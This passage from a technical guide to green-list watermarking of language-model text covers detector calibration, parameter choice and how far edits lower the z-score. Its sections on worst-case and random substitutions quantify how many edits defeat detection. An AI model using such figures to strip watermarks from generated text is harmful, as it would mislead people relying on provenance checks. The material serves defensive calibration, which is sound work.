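KGW's shuffle puts exactly a share gamma of the vocabulary on the green list. The colours of two tokens on the same list are therefore not quite independent: if one is green, there is one place fewer for the other. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models*, work out what this does to the z-score. Their subject is a type of model that can fill in words in any order, but they use the same kind of detector. They show that fixed-size lists make the green count vary slightly less than the formula assumes, and only where different tokens follow the same context. The true variance is the formula's value multiplied by

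1 − (sum over contexts of (n² − n)) / (T(V − 1))

where n is the number of scored tokens that share a context and V is the size of the vocabulary. Even if all 200 tokens of a text shared one list from a vocabulary of 50,000, the variance would fall by only 0.4%.

In simulations, Gloaguen and colleagues compared fixed-size lists with lists made by colouring each token independently at random, as in Ceppi and Sanchez's coin-flip method. With a toy vocabulary of 15 tokens, the z-scores from fixed-size lists visibly deviated from the bell curve, while those from independent lists followed it. With a somewhat larger vocabulary, the two were almost the same. Independent lists make the binomial test exact if no n-gram is counted twice, but the improvement is negligible with a real vocabulary.

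Using the same list at every position causes a much larger error. The p-value calculation treats the lists as random, but an operator with a context width of 0 draws one list and keeps it. If that list contains many common English words, nearly every English text will have more green tokens than the calculation expects. Another key might produce a list that gives fewer than expected. The calculated false positive rate can therefore be badly wrong for the key in use, even if it is right on average over all keys.

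Gloaguen and colleagues measured this with 100 keys and 10,000 unwatermarked news texts of 200 tokens, at a nominal rate of 1%:

| What determines the list | Highest rate for any key | Standard deviation between keys |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing but the key (Unigram) | 17.0% | 1.2% |
| Previous token | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Previous two tokens | 1.1% | 0.1% |

Sampling 10,000 texts would produce a standard deviation of 0.1% even if every key had a true rate of exactly 1%, so with two tokens of context the choice of key made no measurable difference. With Unigram, one unlucky key flagged about one human text in six. The detector in this test already counted each distinct token only once, so skipping repeats does not prevent this.

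An operator could raise the threshold for an unlucky key, but Gloaguen and colleagues object that the right threshold would then depend on the kind of text, as it does for a detector that judges style. This dependence is a good reason to prefer a context of at least one token where false accusations would do serious harm. If an operator uses a fixed list anyway, a threshold measured on suitable text is still better than one from a formula known to fail.

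### Calibrating a detector

Calibration means checking the false positive rate on text that certainly has no watermark, and correcting the threshold if the rate is too high. A workable procedure is as follows:

1. Choose the false positive rate from the number of texts the detector will judge. At 3 in 100,000, a platform that scans a million human texts will wrongly flag about 30. If the detector tries several keys on each text, as it must when the operator has rotated them, divide the rate by the number of keys. This is the Bonferroni correction, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend for such cases. With ten keys and an overall rate of one in 100,000, each test has to meet one in a million.
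2. Set the detector to score each distinct n-gram once and to compute the exact binomial p-value. Have it return "too short to judge" when there are too few distinct n-grams to reach the chosen rate.
3. Collect unwatermarked text of the same kind as the text to be judged, with the same languages, subjects, lengths and formatting. Essays are a poor test for a detector that will see source code or bulleted reports, which repeat themselves far more. Text written before the watermark came into use is the safest choice.
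4. Score the collection with the key in use and with several others. Extra keys provide more results from the same texts and show whether a problem comes from the text or from one unlucky key.
5. Compare the share of flagged texts with the nominal rate, starting at 10% and 1%, where even a modest collection produces enough false positives to count. Then move towards the chosen rate as far as the collection allows. If no text out of n is flagged, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A clean result on 500 texts therefore rules out only rates above 0.6%, and confirming one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 results without a single false positive.
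6. If the detector flags too many texts with every key, read the ones with the lowest p-values. Menus, tables, quotations and boilerplate that recur within a text are the likeliest culprits, and a mistake in the code that skips repeats would show up here too. If only the key in use performs badly, replace it before generating text with it. If replacing it is no longer possible, take the threshold from the scores of the unwatermarked texts, and measure it again for every new kind of text and every new scoring rule.

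## Choosing the green-list fraction, the bias and the text length

The threshold determines how often the detector flags human text by mistake. The detector's power, the share of watermarked texts it catches, depends on gamma, delta, the length of the text and how predictable the text is. Power is highest on unedited text, so an operator can first choose gamma, delta and the text length for that case, then add a margin for edits.

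### Evidence per token

Suppose a watermarked text has T scored tokens, each green with an average probability of mu. The expected green count is mu × T, which is (mu − gamma) × T more than chance would give. Dividing this surplus by the standard deviation gives the expected z-score:

expected z = (mu − gamma) T / sqrt(T gamma (1 − gamma)) = sqrt(T) × d

Here d is the per-token signal:

d = (mu − gamma) / sqrt(gamma (1 − gamma))

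*Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (2026) reports a test on the small model GPT-2 in which 62% of tokens were green, where chance would give 25%. Dividing the excess of 0.37 by the per-token standard deviation of 0.433 gives a signal of 0.85. At that strength the z-score averages 4 after 22 tokens and 8.5 after 100, and doubling the z-score takes four times as much text.

An average of 4 is not enough for reliable detection at a threshold of 4, since about half of the texts would fall below it. With a gamma of 0.5, the bell curve gives these approximate lengths:

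| Signal d | Green tokens | Length for an average z of 4 | Length for 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 80% | 45 | 79 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 178 | 345 |
| 0.1 | 55% | 1,600 | 3,180 |

A small increase in d can greatly reduce the number of missed texts. At 100 tokens, raising d from 0.5 to 0.6 moves the average z-score only from 5 to 6, but cuts the share of missed texts from about 12% to 0.6%. *Optimized Couplings for Watermarking Large Language Models* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) likewise says that small gains on a single token compound into exponential gains over many.

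A more sophisticated test on the same token colours would not improve detection much. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) leaves green lists out of its experiments because, with only two colours, the alternative tests it studies reduce to the usual green count.

### The two effects of gamma

Gamma sets the fraction of tokens expected to be green without a watermark, and therefore how far a watermark can raise that fraction. If every token were green, d would be sqrt((1 − gamma)/gamma), which is 1 for a gamma of 0.5, 1.73 for 0.25 and 3 for 0.1. Each green token is therefore stronger evidence of a watermark when the green list is small. But a small list gives the bias fewer plausible tokens to promote, so the model picks green tokens less often.

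The balance is easy to calculate for a very even distribution, in which thousands of next tokens are about equally likely. The green tokens then hold a share gamma of the probability before the bias. Putting that share into the formula for P(green), with alpha = exp(delta), gives

d = (alpha − 1) sqrt(gamma (1 − gamma)) / (1 + (alpha − 1) gamma)

This peaks at gamma = 1/(1 + alpha), the point at which the bias makes exactly half of the tokens green. For a delta of 2, the best gamma is about 0.12. The values of d below are theoretical, worked out from the formula for this ideal case rather than taken from an experiment:

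| Gamma | Delta 1 | Delta 2 | Delta 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| 0.25 | 0.52 | 1.07 | 1.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 1.17 | 2.81 |

At a delta of 2, most of the gain from shrinking the green list comes from lowering gamma from 0.5 to 0.25. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found a similar advantage for small lists in practice. When they plotted average z-scores against perplexity for 200-token texts from OPT-1.3B, a gamma of 0.1 gave the best trade-off.

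Larger green lists work better for predictable text. If only two tokens are plausible and they are equally likely, the bias has an effect only when one is green and the other is red, which happens most often when the two lists are the same size. For two such tokens, d = sqrt(gamma (1 − gamma)) × (alpha − 1)/(alpha + 1). At a delta of 2, this is 0.38 for a gamma of 0.5, 0.33 for 0.25 and 0.23 for 0.1. Equal lists are also best when one token is nearly certain.

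A gamma of 0.25 is a sensible compromise at a delta of 2. Its signal is 9% below the best possible value for the even distribution and 13% below the best for the two-token case. A gamma of 0.1 is almost ideal for the even distribution but loses 40% of the signal in the two-token case, and a gamma of 0.5 loses 35% for the even distribution.

Experiments on diffusion language models, which can fill in tokens in any order, give conflicting results on gamma. *DMark* (2025) reports that, with a delta of 2, 96.6% of watermarked web texts were detected at a gamma of 0.25 but only 60.6% at 0.75. The paper recommends a gamma of 0.5, where the detection rate was over 92%. Gloaguen and colleagues found that gamma made little difference to the trade-off between power and quality, and that at a fixed delta of 4 a smaller gamma weakened the watermark. The even-distribution formula predicts that a smaller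 gamma would strengthen it at that delta. Predictable text could explain their result, but their watermark also differs from KGW in how it chooses tokens, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Predicting the green count from entropy

Real text mixes open choices with near-certain tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues summarise the mixture with spike entropy, a measure of how far the probability is from being concentrated on one or a few tokens. For next-token probabilities p(k) and a constant m, it is

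S = sum over all tokens k of p(k) / (1 + m p(k))

The constant, which they call the modulus, depends on the watermark settings:

m = (1 − gamma)(alpha − 1) / (1 + (alpha − 1) gamma)

For a gamma of 0.5 and a delta of 2, m is 0.76. Spike entropy then ranges from 0.57, when one token is certain, to almost 1, when all tokens in a large vocabulary are equally likely. The four weather tokens have a spike entropy of 0.78, and the Principia example is very close to the minimum.

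Their theorem assumes that the green lists are random and that the model samples its tokens. If the average spike entropy over a text is at least S, the expected green count is at least

T × S × alpha gamma / (1 + (alpha − 1) gamma)

The last factor is the chance of a green token when all tokens are equally likely before the bias is added, which is 0.88 at these settings. At the minimum spike entropy, the bound falls to gamma × T, the number of green tokens expected without a watermark.

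Kirchenbauer and colleagues give an example in which OPT-1.3B continues news articles for 200 tokens. The average spike entropy was 0.807, so the bound is 200 × 0.807 × 0.88 = 142.2 green tokens. The texts averaged 159.5, which corresponds to a z-score of 8.4 and a per-token signal of 0.60. A z-score threshold of 4 requires about 128 green tokens.

The detector caught 98.4% of these texts, close to the 98.6% derived from the bound, but the agreement is partly a coincidence. The calculation behind the 98.6% covers only chance variation around a pessimistic average of 142.2 green tokens. With the measured average of 159.5, the same calculation gives a miss rate of only about one text in two million. The detector missed 1.6% because some texts had far less entropy than the average. It missed none of the texts in the top three quarters by spike entropy.

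An operator should look at the weakest texts as well as the average. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found the theorem's bound quite tight for small values of delta but too low for large ones, which makes it a cautious planning tool at high settings.

### Measured power on unedited text

The 2023 experiments used about 500 texts of 200 tokens for each setting:

| Delta | Gamma | Power at threshold 4 | Power at threshold 5 | Power at threshold 4, eight beams |
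|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 76.7% | 50.4% | 87.3% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 72.9% | 48.2% | 81.9% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 98.4% | 97.8% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 99.4% | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 99.6% | 99.2% | 100% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 100% | 99.8% | 100% |

Raising the bias, delta, from 1 to 2 affects detection far more than changing the green-list fraction, gamma, from 0.5 to 0.25. With ordinary sampling and a delta of 2, the detector missed eight texts at a gamma of 0.5 and three at 0.25, a difference that could easily be chance. Raising the detection threshold from 4 to 5 makes little difference at a delta of 2, but at a delta of 1 it loses a third of the detected texts, because many of them score just above 4.

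OPT-1.3B is small and old. The 2026 tests that Ceppi and Sanchez ran on Qwen3-8B also measured detection. The last column below is an estimate from their averages and standard deviations, on the assumption that the scores follow a bell curve:

| Delta | Gamma | Average z | Standard deviation | AUC | Estimated power at threshold 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.19 | 1.26 | 0.972 | 26% |
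| 1 | 0.25 | 3.21 | 1.44 | 0.96 | 29% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5.80 | 1.63 | 0.995 | 87% |
| 2 | 0.25 | 6.93 | 2.07 | 0.995 | 92% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 10.26 | 1.93 | 1.00 | over 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.25 | 15.54 | 3.43 | 1.00 | over 99.9% |

At a delta of 1, the detector would miss about three quarters of the watermarked texts at a threshold of 4, even though the AUC is 0.97. At a delta of 2, the z-scores have a standard deviation of 1.63. With a gamma of 0.5, chance variation in the colours would produce a standard deviation of at most 1, so most of the variance comes from differences in entropy and repetition between texts.

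In these results, real text also falls between the two ideal cases. At a delta of 2, lowering gamma from 0.5 to 0.25 raised the average z-score by 19%. The formulas predict a 40% rise for an even distribution and a 13% fall for two equally likely tokens.

The smaller gamma still gave a higher z-score when text quality was similar. A gamma of 0.25 with a delta of 5 gave an average z-score of 15.5, while a gamma of 0.5 with a delta of 10 gave 11.8 at nearly the same perplexity. Both settings damage the text too much for normal use. At a delta of 1, the two values of gamma performed about equally.

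Chatbots are harder to watermark than these experiments suggest. OPT-1.3B was a base model, which only continues text, whereas developers train chat models further to follow instructions. Bahri and Wieting (2025), in *Improving Detection of Watermarked Language Models*, note that this training can leave little entropy. In one of their tests, watermark detection alone was 75% accurate on the fifth of prompts with the least entropy, and adding a style classifier raised accuracy to over 95%.

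Related watermarks depend on entropy in the same way. *More Haste, Less Speed* (2026) measured three of them, including SynthID, and found that the expected share of green tokens was closer to its baseline when entropy was low. Fernandez and colleagues watermarked existing documents by having a model rephrase them, which worked well on encyclopedia articles and books but poorly on code. *An Entropy-based Text Watermarking Detection Method* (2024) tries to recover some of the lost detection power by giving predictable tokens less weight in the score.

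### Memorized and templated text

Most of the failures that Kirchenbauer and colleagues show are texts in which each next word was almost fully determined. In one, OPT-1.3B continued a sports report with a player's quotation that it had evidently memorized. The opening of the continuation matched the human original word for word, with or without the watermark. The text had a spike entropy of 0.58, almost the minimum, and a z-score of −1.13.

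No z-score threshold can distinguish a model's exact copy of a human-written passage from the original, because a detector that flagged the copy would also flag the original. A much larger bias delta could prevent an exact copy, but only by making the model misquote the passage.

Templates have a milder effect. A watermarked ice hockey bulletin, with a fixed pattern of dates, times and statistics, had a spike entropy of 0.62 and a z-score of 2.40. The model had some choice of names and numbers but very little in the pattern around them. A longer text of the same kind might pass the threshold if it contained enough new material.

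A low-entropy text can also get a misleadingly high z-score. One output kept repeating "Haley's, 77" and scored 11.17, although its spike entropy was also only 0.62. At that entropy, the theorem guarantees about 109 green tokens out of 200, which would give a z-score of only 1.3. The repeated phrase evidently contained green tokens that the detector counted again with each repetition. An operator whose detector skips repeated n-grams should also skip them when measuring detection power.

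### Adjusting the bias to the text

A fixed delta produces a much stronger watermark in the answers to some prompts than in others. *Towards Better Statistical Understanding of Watermarking LLMs* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares asking for the capital of the United Kingdom with asking for a favourite colour. An operator would have to use a larger delta for the question about the capital to make the two answers equally detectable.

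They measure the damage to the model's output with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For a given text and a given average rise in the probability of green tokens, they prove that a constant delta causes the least divergence. But the best constant differs between texts, and the program cannot compute it until the text is finished. Their algorithm therefore adjusts delta after each token, raising it if the bias has added less green probability than the target and lowering it if the bias has added more.

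The divergence also limits how short a detectable text can be. Cai and colleagues prove that, for any detector, the false positive rate and the share of missed texts must add up to at least

1 − sqrt(1 − exp(−KL))

Here KL is the divergence for the whole text, measured against the same model without a watermark. With a gamma of 0.5 and a delta of 2, each token adds about 0.33 when the next-token distribution is even. At that rate, the two error rates add up to at least 10% after five tokens and at least 0.4% after 15. Predictable text adds less divergence per token, so it needs more tokens to reach the same limits.

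### A procedure for choosing the settings

1. Start from the calibrated threshold and keep it. Lowering it later to rescue a weak watermark would expose more human authors to false accusations.
2. Collect a few hundred prompts for each kind of text the system will produce, such as essays, short answers and code. Use the production model and its normal temperature.
3. Generate text with gammas of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1 and with deltas from 1 to 3. A gamma of 0.25 and a delta of 2 make a good starting point. Choose one gamma for everything and adjust only delta to the kind of text.
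4. At each position that the detector will score, record the total probability of the green tokens after the bias. Average it over each text to get mu, then calculate d. This is less noisy than counting the colours of the sampled tokens and needs no further model runs. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials*, tested the idea on 512 news prompts with OPT-1.3B. It reduced the variance of the estimated average z-score by 16% to 53%, depending on delta and length. A related method for estimating power typically achieved with 2,560 texts the precision of 4,000.
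5. Reject settings that do too much damage. Check perplexity and diversity for prose, and run the programs when the output is code. Among the remaining settings, prefer the one with the highest power on the weaker texts, even if another has a higher average z-score.
6. Calculate a minimum length from a weak text, for example one whose d is lower than that of 90% of the sample. For 95% power, the approximate length is

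   T = ((threshold + 1.645 × sigma) / d)², where sigma = sqrt(mu (1 − mu) / (gamma (1 − gamma)))

With a gamma of 0.25, a threshold of 4 and a d of 0.25, about 36% of the tokens are green and the minimum length is roughly 540 scored tokens. Texts need extra length to allow for repeated n-grams, which the detector skips, and for any editing that it should tolerate. A test on new texts of that length, generated from new prompts, shows how many the detector catches. If it catches all of 300, the true share of missed texts could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence.

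Below this minimum length, a positive result is still valid if an exact test meets the chosen false positive rate, but a negative result doesn't rule out a watermark because the text is too short.

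## Calculating how far edits lower the z-score

Editing a watermarked text replaces some of the model's words with words chosen by someone who does not know the green lists. Unless the green list is fixed, each edit also changes the lists that the detector uses for the next few tokens. Both effects are easy to count, so an operator can estimate the new z-score from the number and type of edits.

### One edit in a ten-token sentence

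Suppose a model using LeftHash with a gamma of 0.5 writes "The weather today was very cold and overcast by noon", and each word is one token. The detector skips "The" because no word comes before it. Suppose seven of the other nine words are green, all except "today" and "by". By chance, an average of 4.5 would be green, with a standard deviation of 1.5, so the z-score is (7 − 4.5) / 1.5 = 1.67.

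An editor replaces "very" with "quite". The list after "was" stays the same, but "quite" is as likely to be red as green. The next word, "cold", has not changed, but its list now depends on "quite" instead of "very", so it is also equally likely to be red or green. Every other word keeps its colour, because neither it nor the word before it has changed. On average, one of the two new colours is green, which leaves 6 green words and a z-score of 1.0. If both are red, the score drops to 0.33, and if both are green, it does not change.

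Inserting "again" before "very" adds a token with a random colour and gives "very" a new list, because "very" now follows "again". "Cold" still follows "very", so it keeps its colour. Deleting "very" instead removes one green token and gives "cold" a new list, based on "was".

| Edit | Scored tokens | Green tokens that keep their colour | New random colours | Expected z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | 0 | 1.67 |
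| "very" becomes "quite" | 9 | 5 | 2 | 1.00 |
| "again" added before "very" | 10 | 6 | 2 | 1.26 |
| "very" deleted | 8 | 5 | 1 | 1.06 |

With a fixed list, the substitution would change only the colour of "quite". With a context width of 4 and the additive method, it would change the colours of five of the six tokens that the detector can score, all except "noon".

The general rule for a context width of h, when every context token affects the list, is:

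| Edit | Watermarked positions lost | New random colours | Change in T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | h + 1 | h + 1 | none |
| Insertion | h | h + 1 | +1 |
| Deletion | h + 1 | h | −1 |

*Detecting Post-generation Edits to Watermarked LLM Outputs via Combinatorial Watermarking* (2025) gives a similar count for a related watermark that checks windows of w tokens. Each edit breaks at most w windows, and only insertions and deletions change the total number of windows.

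A single edit barely lowers the z-score of a longer text. If 80% of 200 scored tokens are green and gamma is 0.5, the expected z-score is 8.5. With LeftHash, one substitution lowers it by about 0.085, and one insertion or deletion by about 0.064. An insertion lowers the score less than a substitution because it destroys one fewer watermarked position, though it also adds noise by lengthening the text. A deletion destroys as many positions as a substitution, but shortening the text reduces the noise, which offsets part of the loss.

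*Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the expected loss of green tokens from one edit. With a gamma of 0.5, an edit that affects R positions lowers the green count by R(2P − 1)/2 on average, where P is the share of watermarked tokens that are green. If 80% of the tokens are green and the edit affects two positions, the loss is 0.6 green tokens, the same as in the 200-token example.

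For any mixture of edits, the expected z-score is

expected z = s × sqrt(T) × d

where T is the number of scored tokens after editing, d is the per-token signal before editing, and s is the surviving fraction, the share of scored positions whose token and context are both unchanged.

An edit affects the colours of only nearby tokens because each green list depends on neighbouring tokens, not on position in the text. Moving an intact paragraph creates new neighbours at only three joins, so at most 3h tokens change colour. Adding 200 human-written tokens after the 200 watermarked ones leaves the watermarked tokens unchanged, but the z-score falls from 8.5 to 6.0 because the noise grows. Deleting half of the watermarked text also lowers the score to 6.0.

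### When a changed character alters the tokens

The detector receives text, not the model's original tokens, so it has to tokenize the text again. A small change in spelling can produce different tokens. *ByteMark* (2026) shows that the split also depends heavily on the tokenizer's training. Of six tokenizers, one keeps "watermark" whole, four split it into two pieces and one splits it into three.

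A typing error can turn "overcast" from one token into three. With LeftHash, this replaces two watermarked positions, "overcast" and the word after it, with four randomly coloured ones. In the 200-token example, the z-score falls by 0.127, 1.5 times the drop from an ordinary substitution. With a fixed list, it falls by 0.084, twice the drop from an ordinary substitution with that list.

Even formatting can have this effect. In an example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, replacing a line break changes the tokens of the next word. They recommend that the detector standardise spaces and characters before computing hashes, and note that most tokens in an ordinary sentence are not vulnerable to such changes. *Tokenization-Invariant Watermarking* (Li, 2026) avoids the problem by scoring bytes, the units in which computers store text, so the detector does not need a tokenizer.

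Unedited text can also split into different tokens from the ones the model generated. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "nobody", whose tokens change when a program converts them to text and splits the text again. *Look It Up* (2026) cites measurements by Yan and Murawaki on Llama 2 7B, in which typically fewer than 0.3% of tokens were affected, but 33.6% of 200-token texts contained at least one affected token.

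For KGW, one such token in a 200-token text lowers the z-score by only about a tenth of a point. In the watermark from *Look It Up*, each token carries one bit of a message, so an extra token shifts every bit after it. To prevent this, the generator checks after each token that the text still splits into the same number of tokens, and redraws the token if it does not.

### Random substitutions

Suppose an editor who does not know the key replaces each token with probability e, independently of the others. A position keeps its watermark only if its own token and all h context tokens are unchanged. The surviving fraction is therefore

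s = (1 − e)^(h + 1)

Let mu be the probability that a token was green before editing. A surviving position is still green with probability mu, and any other position is green with probability gamma. The expected green count is

T × (s mu + (1 − s) gamma) = gamma T + s (mu − gamma) T

Substitutions do not change T, so the standard deviation in the z-score formula stays the same. The expected z-score after editing is therefore s times its old value, where s is the fraction of positions left intact. With a context width of 1, replacing 20% of the tokens leaves 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the positions intact and lowers the expected score by 36%.

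*TANGO* (2026) proves the same formula for a different watermark, with h + 1 replaced by the number of tokens used to compute each score. According to *Watermarking* (2026), this kind of calculation assumes that the substitutions are independent, the editor does not know the key, the length and token boundaries do not change, and an affected position behaves like unwatermarked text.

The next table gives theoretical z-scores for the 200-token example, calculated from the surviving fraction and not measured in an experiment:

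| Tokens replaced | h = 0 | h = 1 | h = 4, additive | h = 4, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 10% | 7.6 | 6.9 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| 20% | 6.8 | 5.4 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| 30% | 5.9 | 4.2 | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| 40% | 5.1 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 2.4 |
| Share replaced when expected z is 4 | 53% | 31% | 14% | 26% |

At the shares in the last row, the detector misses about half of the texts. With a context width of 1, the bell curve gives a power of about 93% when 20% of the text is replaced, 55% at 30% and 17% at 40%. These figures assume that all the texts start with the same watermark strength. Real texts vary, so some would become undetectable after far fewer edits and others only after far more.

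In longer texts, the watermark remains detectable after more editing. With 1,000 tokens and the same share of green tokens, the expected z-score starts at 19.0. With a context width of 1, the z-score falls to 4 only when the editor has replaced about 54% of the tokens.

Gamma and delta affect the starting score but not the proportion lost. In the LeftHash tests by Ceppi and Sanchez, unedited texts with a delta of 2 averaged 5.80 at a gamma of 0.5 and 6.93 at 0.25. Replacing 20% of the tokens would lower both averages by 36%, to 3.7 and 4.4. They would fall to 4 with about 17% and 24% of the tokens replaced, respectively. Both percentages are well below the 31% in the table because these texts have a weaker watermark than the example.

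### How the hashing method changes the loss

A wide context weakens the additive method most because changing any context token produces a new list. Kirchenbauer and colleagues call this "attack amplification" and suggest a context width of only 2 or 3 for this method. With a width of 5, one changed token randomises the lists of the next five tokens. If all five were green and gamma is 0.5, this adds 2.5 red tokens on average.

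The minimum method keeps only the smallest hash result. Kirchenbauer and colleagues originally put the chance that replacing one of h context tokens changes the list at 1/h, or 25% for a width of 4. That figure counts only cases where the replaced token had the smallest result. The new token can also produce a new smallest result, which raises the chance to 2/(h + 1), or 40%. The table includes this effect, and the minimum method at a width of 4 still tolerates nearly twice as many substitutions as the additive method.

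The skip method hashes only the token furthest back in the context, so each substitution affects two positions, as with a context width of 1. But an insertion or deletion changes which token is h places back for each of the next h tokens. In their follow-up, Kirchenbauer and colleagues describe the method as robust to changes in the nearer context tokens but susceptible to insertions and deletions.

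### Where the edits fall

Real edits are seldom spread at random. Suppose an editor replaces a single block of 40 tokens in the 200-token text. With a context width of 1, this affects 41 positions, and the expected z-score is 6.7, compared with 5.4 for random substitutions. With a width of 4 and the additive method, it affects 44 positions, and the expected score is 6.6, compared with 2.8. With a fixed list, the score is 6.8 in both cases. Rewriting a few whole sentences therefore lowers the z-score of a wide-context watermark much less than changing the same number of words throughout the text.

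The formula also assumes that editors are equally likely to change words where the watermark is strong and words where it is weak. The watermark is strongest where several words would fit, which is also where an editor is most likely to prefer a different one. Someone who changes mainly adjectives and phrasing could remove more of the signal than the formula predicts, while someone who corrects names and dates could remove less.

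### The worst case

A worst-case bound assumes the editor knows the green lists and chooses every change to do the most damage. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate one for 1,000 tokens written under the hard rule, with a gamma of 0.5. All the tokens are green, so the z-score starts at 31.6. Each change can turn at most two tokens red, the changed one and the one after it, so changing 200 tokens leaves at least 600 green and a z-score of at least 6.3, still well above the threshold.

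Someone who didn't know the lists would produce only about 200 red tokens with the same number of changes, leaving a z-score of 19. The random-substitution formula gives a slightly higher score, 20.2, because some random changes fall next to each other and affect the same position.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues conclude that removing the watermark from a long text requires changing roughly a quarter of the tokens or more. In their 1,000-token example, 219 worst-case changes would bring the z-score below 4, and 250 would bring it to zero. This is true only if every token starts green. If only 800 were green, as the soft rule might produce, 119 worst-case changes would bring the z-score below 4.

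Wu and colleagues use this kind of count to derive a certificate, a guarantee that detection will survive a given number of edits. If one edit can affect at most R scores and change each by at most B, then b edits can lower the total by at most b × R × B. The text remains detectable as long as its total exceeds the threshold by more than that amount. In KGW, B is 1, because each token counts as either 0 or 1, and R is at most h + 1.

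A text with 160 green tokens out of 200 needs at least 129 to pass a threshold of 4. The certificate then gives:

| Context width | Edits that cannot prevent detection | Random substitutions before expected z reaches 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | about 106 |
| 1 | 15 | about 63 |
| 4 (additive) | 6 | about 28 |

The guarantee assumes that every edit turns green tokens red, which is far worse than the average case. It is useful mainly for showing that a few corrections, whatever they were, could not have changed the detector's result.

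The certificate assumes a fixed required green count, although an insertion lengthens the text and raises that count. In this example, each insertion raises it by only about 0.57 tokens. An insertion also destroys one fewer watermarked position than a substitution, so the numbers in the table remain valid. Li derives a similar guarantee for the byte-level watermark, in which the threshold rises with the length of the text. The numbers above count changed tokens rather than keystrokes, so a typing error that splits one token into three counts as three edits.

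### Is a fixed list twice as robust?

Zhao and colleagues claim that their fixed list is "twice as robust" to edits as LeftHash. They base this on two theorems that limit how far any mixture of substitutions, insertions and deletions can lower the z-score. For eta edits to a text of n tokens, the limits as printed are:

- fixed list: (1 + gamma/2) × eta / sqrt(n)
- LeftHash: (2 + gamma/2) × eta / sqrt(n)

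A different term applies when there are many edits relative to the length of the text. At a gamma of 0.5, the two constants are 1.25 and 2.25, so the fixed list has an advantage of a factor of 1.8. This factor approaches 2 only as gamma approaches zero.

The printed limits understate how far edits can lower the z-score. In the example of 200 worst-case changes to 1,000 tokens, the LeftHash theorem limits the drop to 14.2, from 31.6 to 17.4, but direct counting gives a final score of 6.3. The proof uses (x − gamma y) / sqrt(y) as the z-score, where x is the green count and y is the length, which leaves out the division by sqrt(gamma(1 − gamma)). At a gamma of 0.5, restoring that division doubles the possible loss and lowers the guaranteed score to 3.2, which is consistent with the true worst case of 6.3. The proof also omits part of the effect of changing the text's length.

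The missing factor affects both theorems equally, so it does not change the comparison. For substitutions, direct counting supports the claim of "twice", because each substitution affects one position with a fixed list and two with LeftHash. Random insertions and deletions favour the fixed list even more, since each lowers the z-score about three times as much on average with LeftHash. With many random substitutions, the advantage shrinks because the affected positions overlap. In the 200-token example, the fixed list tolerates the replacement of 53% of tokens and LeftHash 31%, a factor of 1.7.

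Wu and colleagues found the same ordering in their experiments. After random replacement of 30% of the tokens, the detector still caught 96% of watermarked texts with the fixed list and 62% with KGW, at a delta of 2 and a false positive rate of 1%.

The drawback of this robustness is that outsiders can infer the list more easily, and an unlucky key produces many more false positives. An operator who cannot accept that risk could require longer texts and use LeftHash, or a wider context with the minimum method if the lists need to be harder to infer.

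### How much more text makes up for the edits

Editing weakens the watermark, but more text can compensate as long as some of the original token sequences survive. Kirchenbauer and colleagues point out that a person rewriting a text tends to reuse phrases and long words. A long word often consists of several tokens, so reusing one can preserve both a token and its context even when the surrounding words change.

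In the follow-up, they describe the strength of the remaining watermark by epsilon, the relative excess of green tokens. The expected green count is then gamma × T × (1 + epsilon), so the per-token signal d equals epsilon × sqrt(gamma / (1 − gamma)). Putting this into z = sqrt(T) × d and solving for T gives the length at which the average score reaches z:

T = z² (1 − gamma) / (gamma epsilon²)

With 80% green tokens and a gamma of 0.5, epsilon is 0.6 and an average z-score of 4 takes about 45 tokens. Random substitutions reduce epsilon to s times its old value, so the necessary length grows by a factor of 1/s². For every-token contexts, that factor is 1 / (1 − e)^(2h + 2):

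| Tokens replaced | h = 0 | h = 1 | h = 4, additive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 2.4 | 9.3 |
| 30% | 2.0 | 4.2 | 35 |
| 40% | 2.8 | 7.7 | 165 |

Replacing 30% of the tokens raises the length needed for an average z-score of 4 from 45 to about 185 tokens with LeftHash, and to almost 1,600 with the additive method at a width of 4. These increases assume that the text is edited at the same rate throughout. Adding unwatermarked text increases T but lowers epsilon and the z-score.

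An operator can use these factors to increase the minimum length to allow for edits. The weak text from the earlier example, with a d of 0.25, needs about 540 scored tokens without edits. With LeftHash, it needs about 820 tokens to allow for 10% random substitutions and about 1,300 to allow for 20%.

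## Testing the detector on edited text

The random-edit formula gives an average z-score for a text of known watermark strength. An operator also needs to know what share of edited texts the detector still catches at a false positive rate low enough to protect human authors. Measuring that share requires testing on real texts, and the result depends heavily on who or what makes the edits and on which statistic the tester reports.

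### Setting up the test

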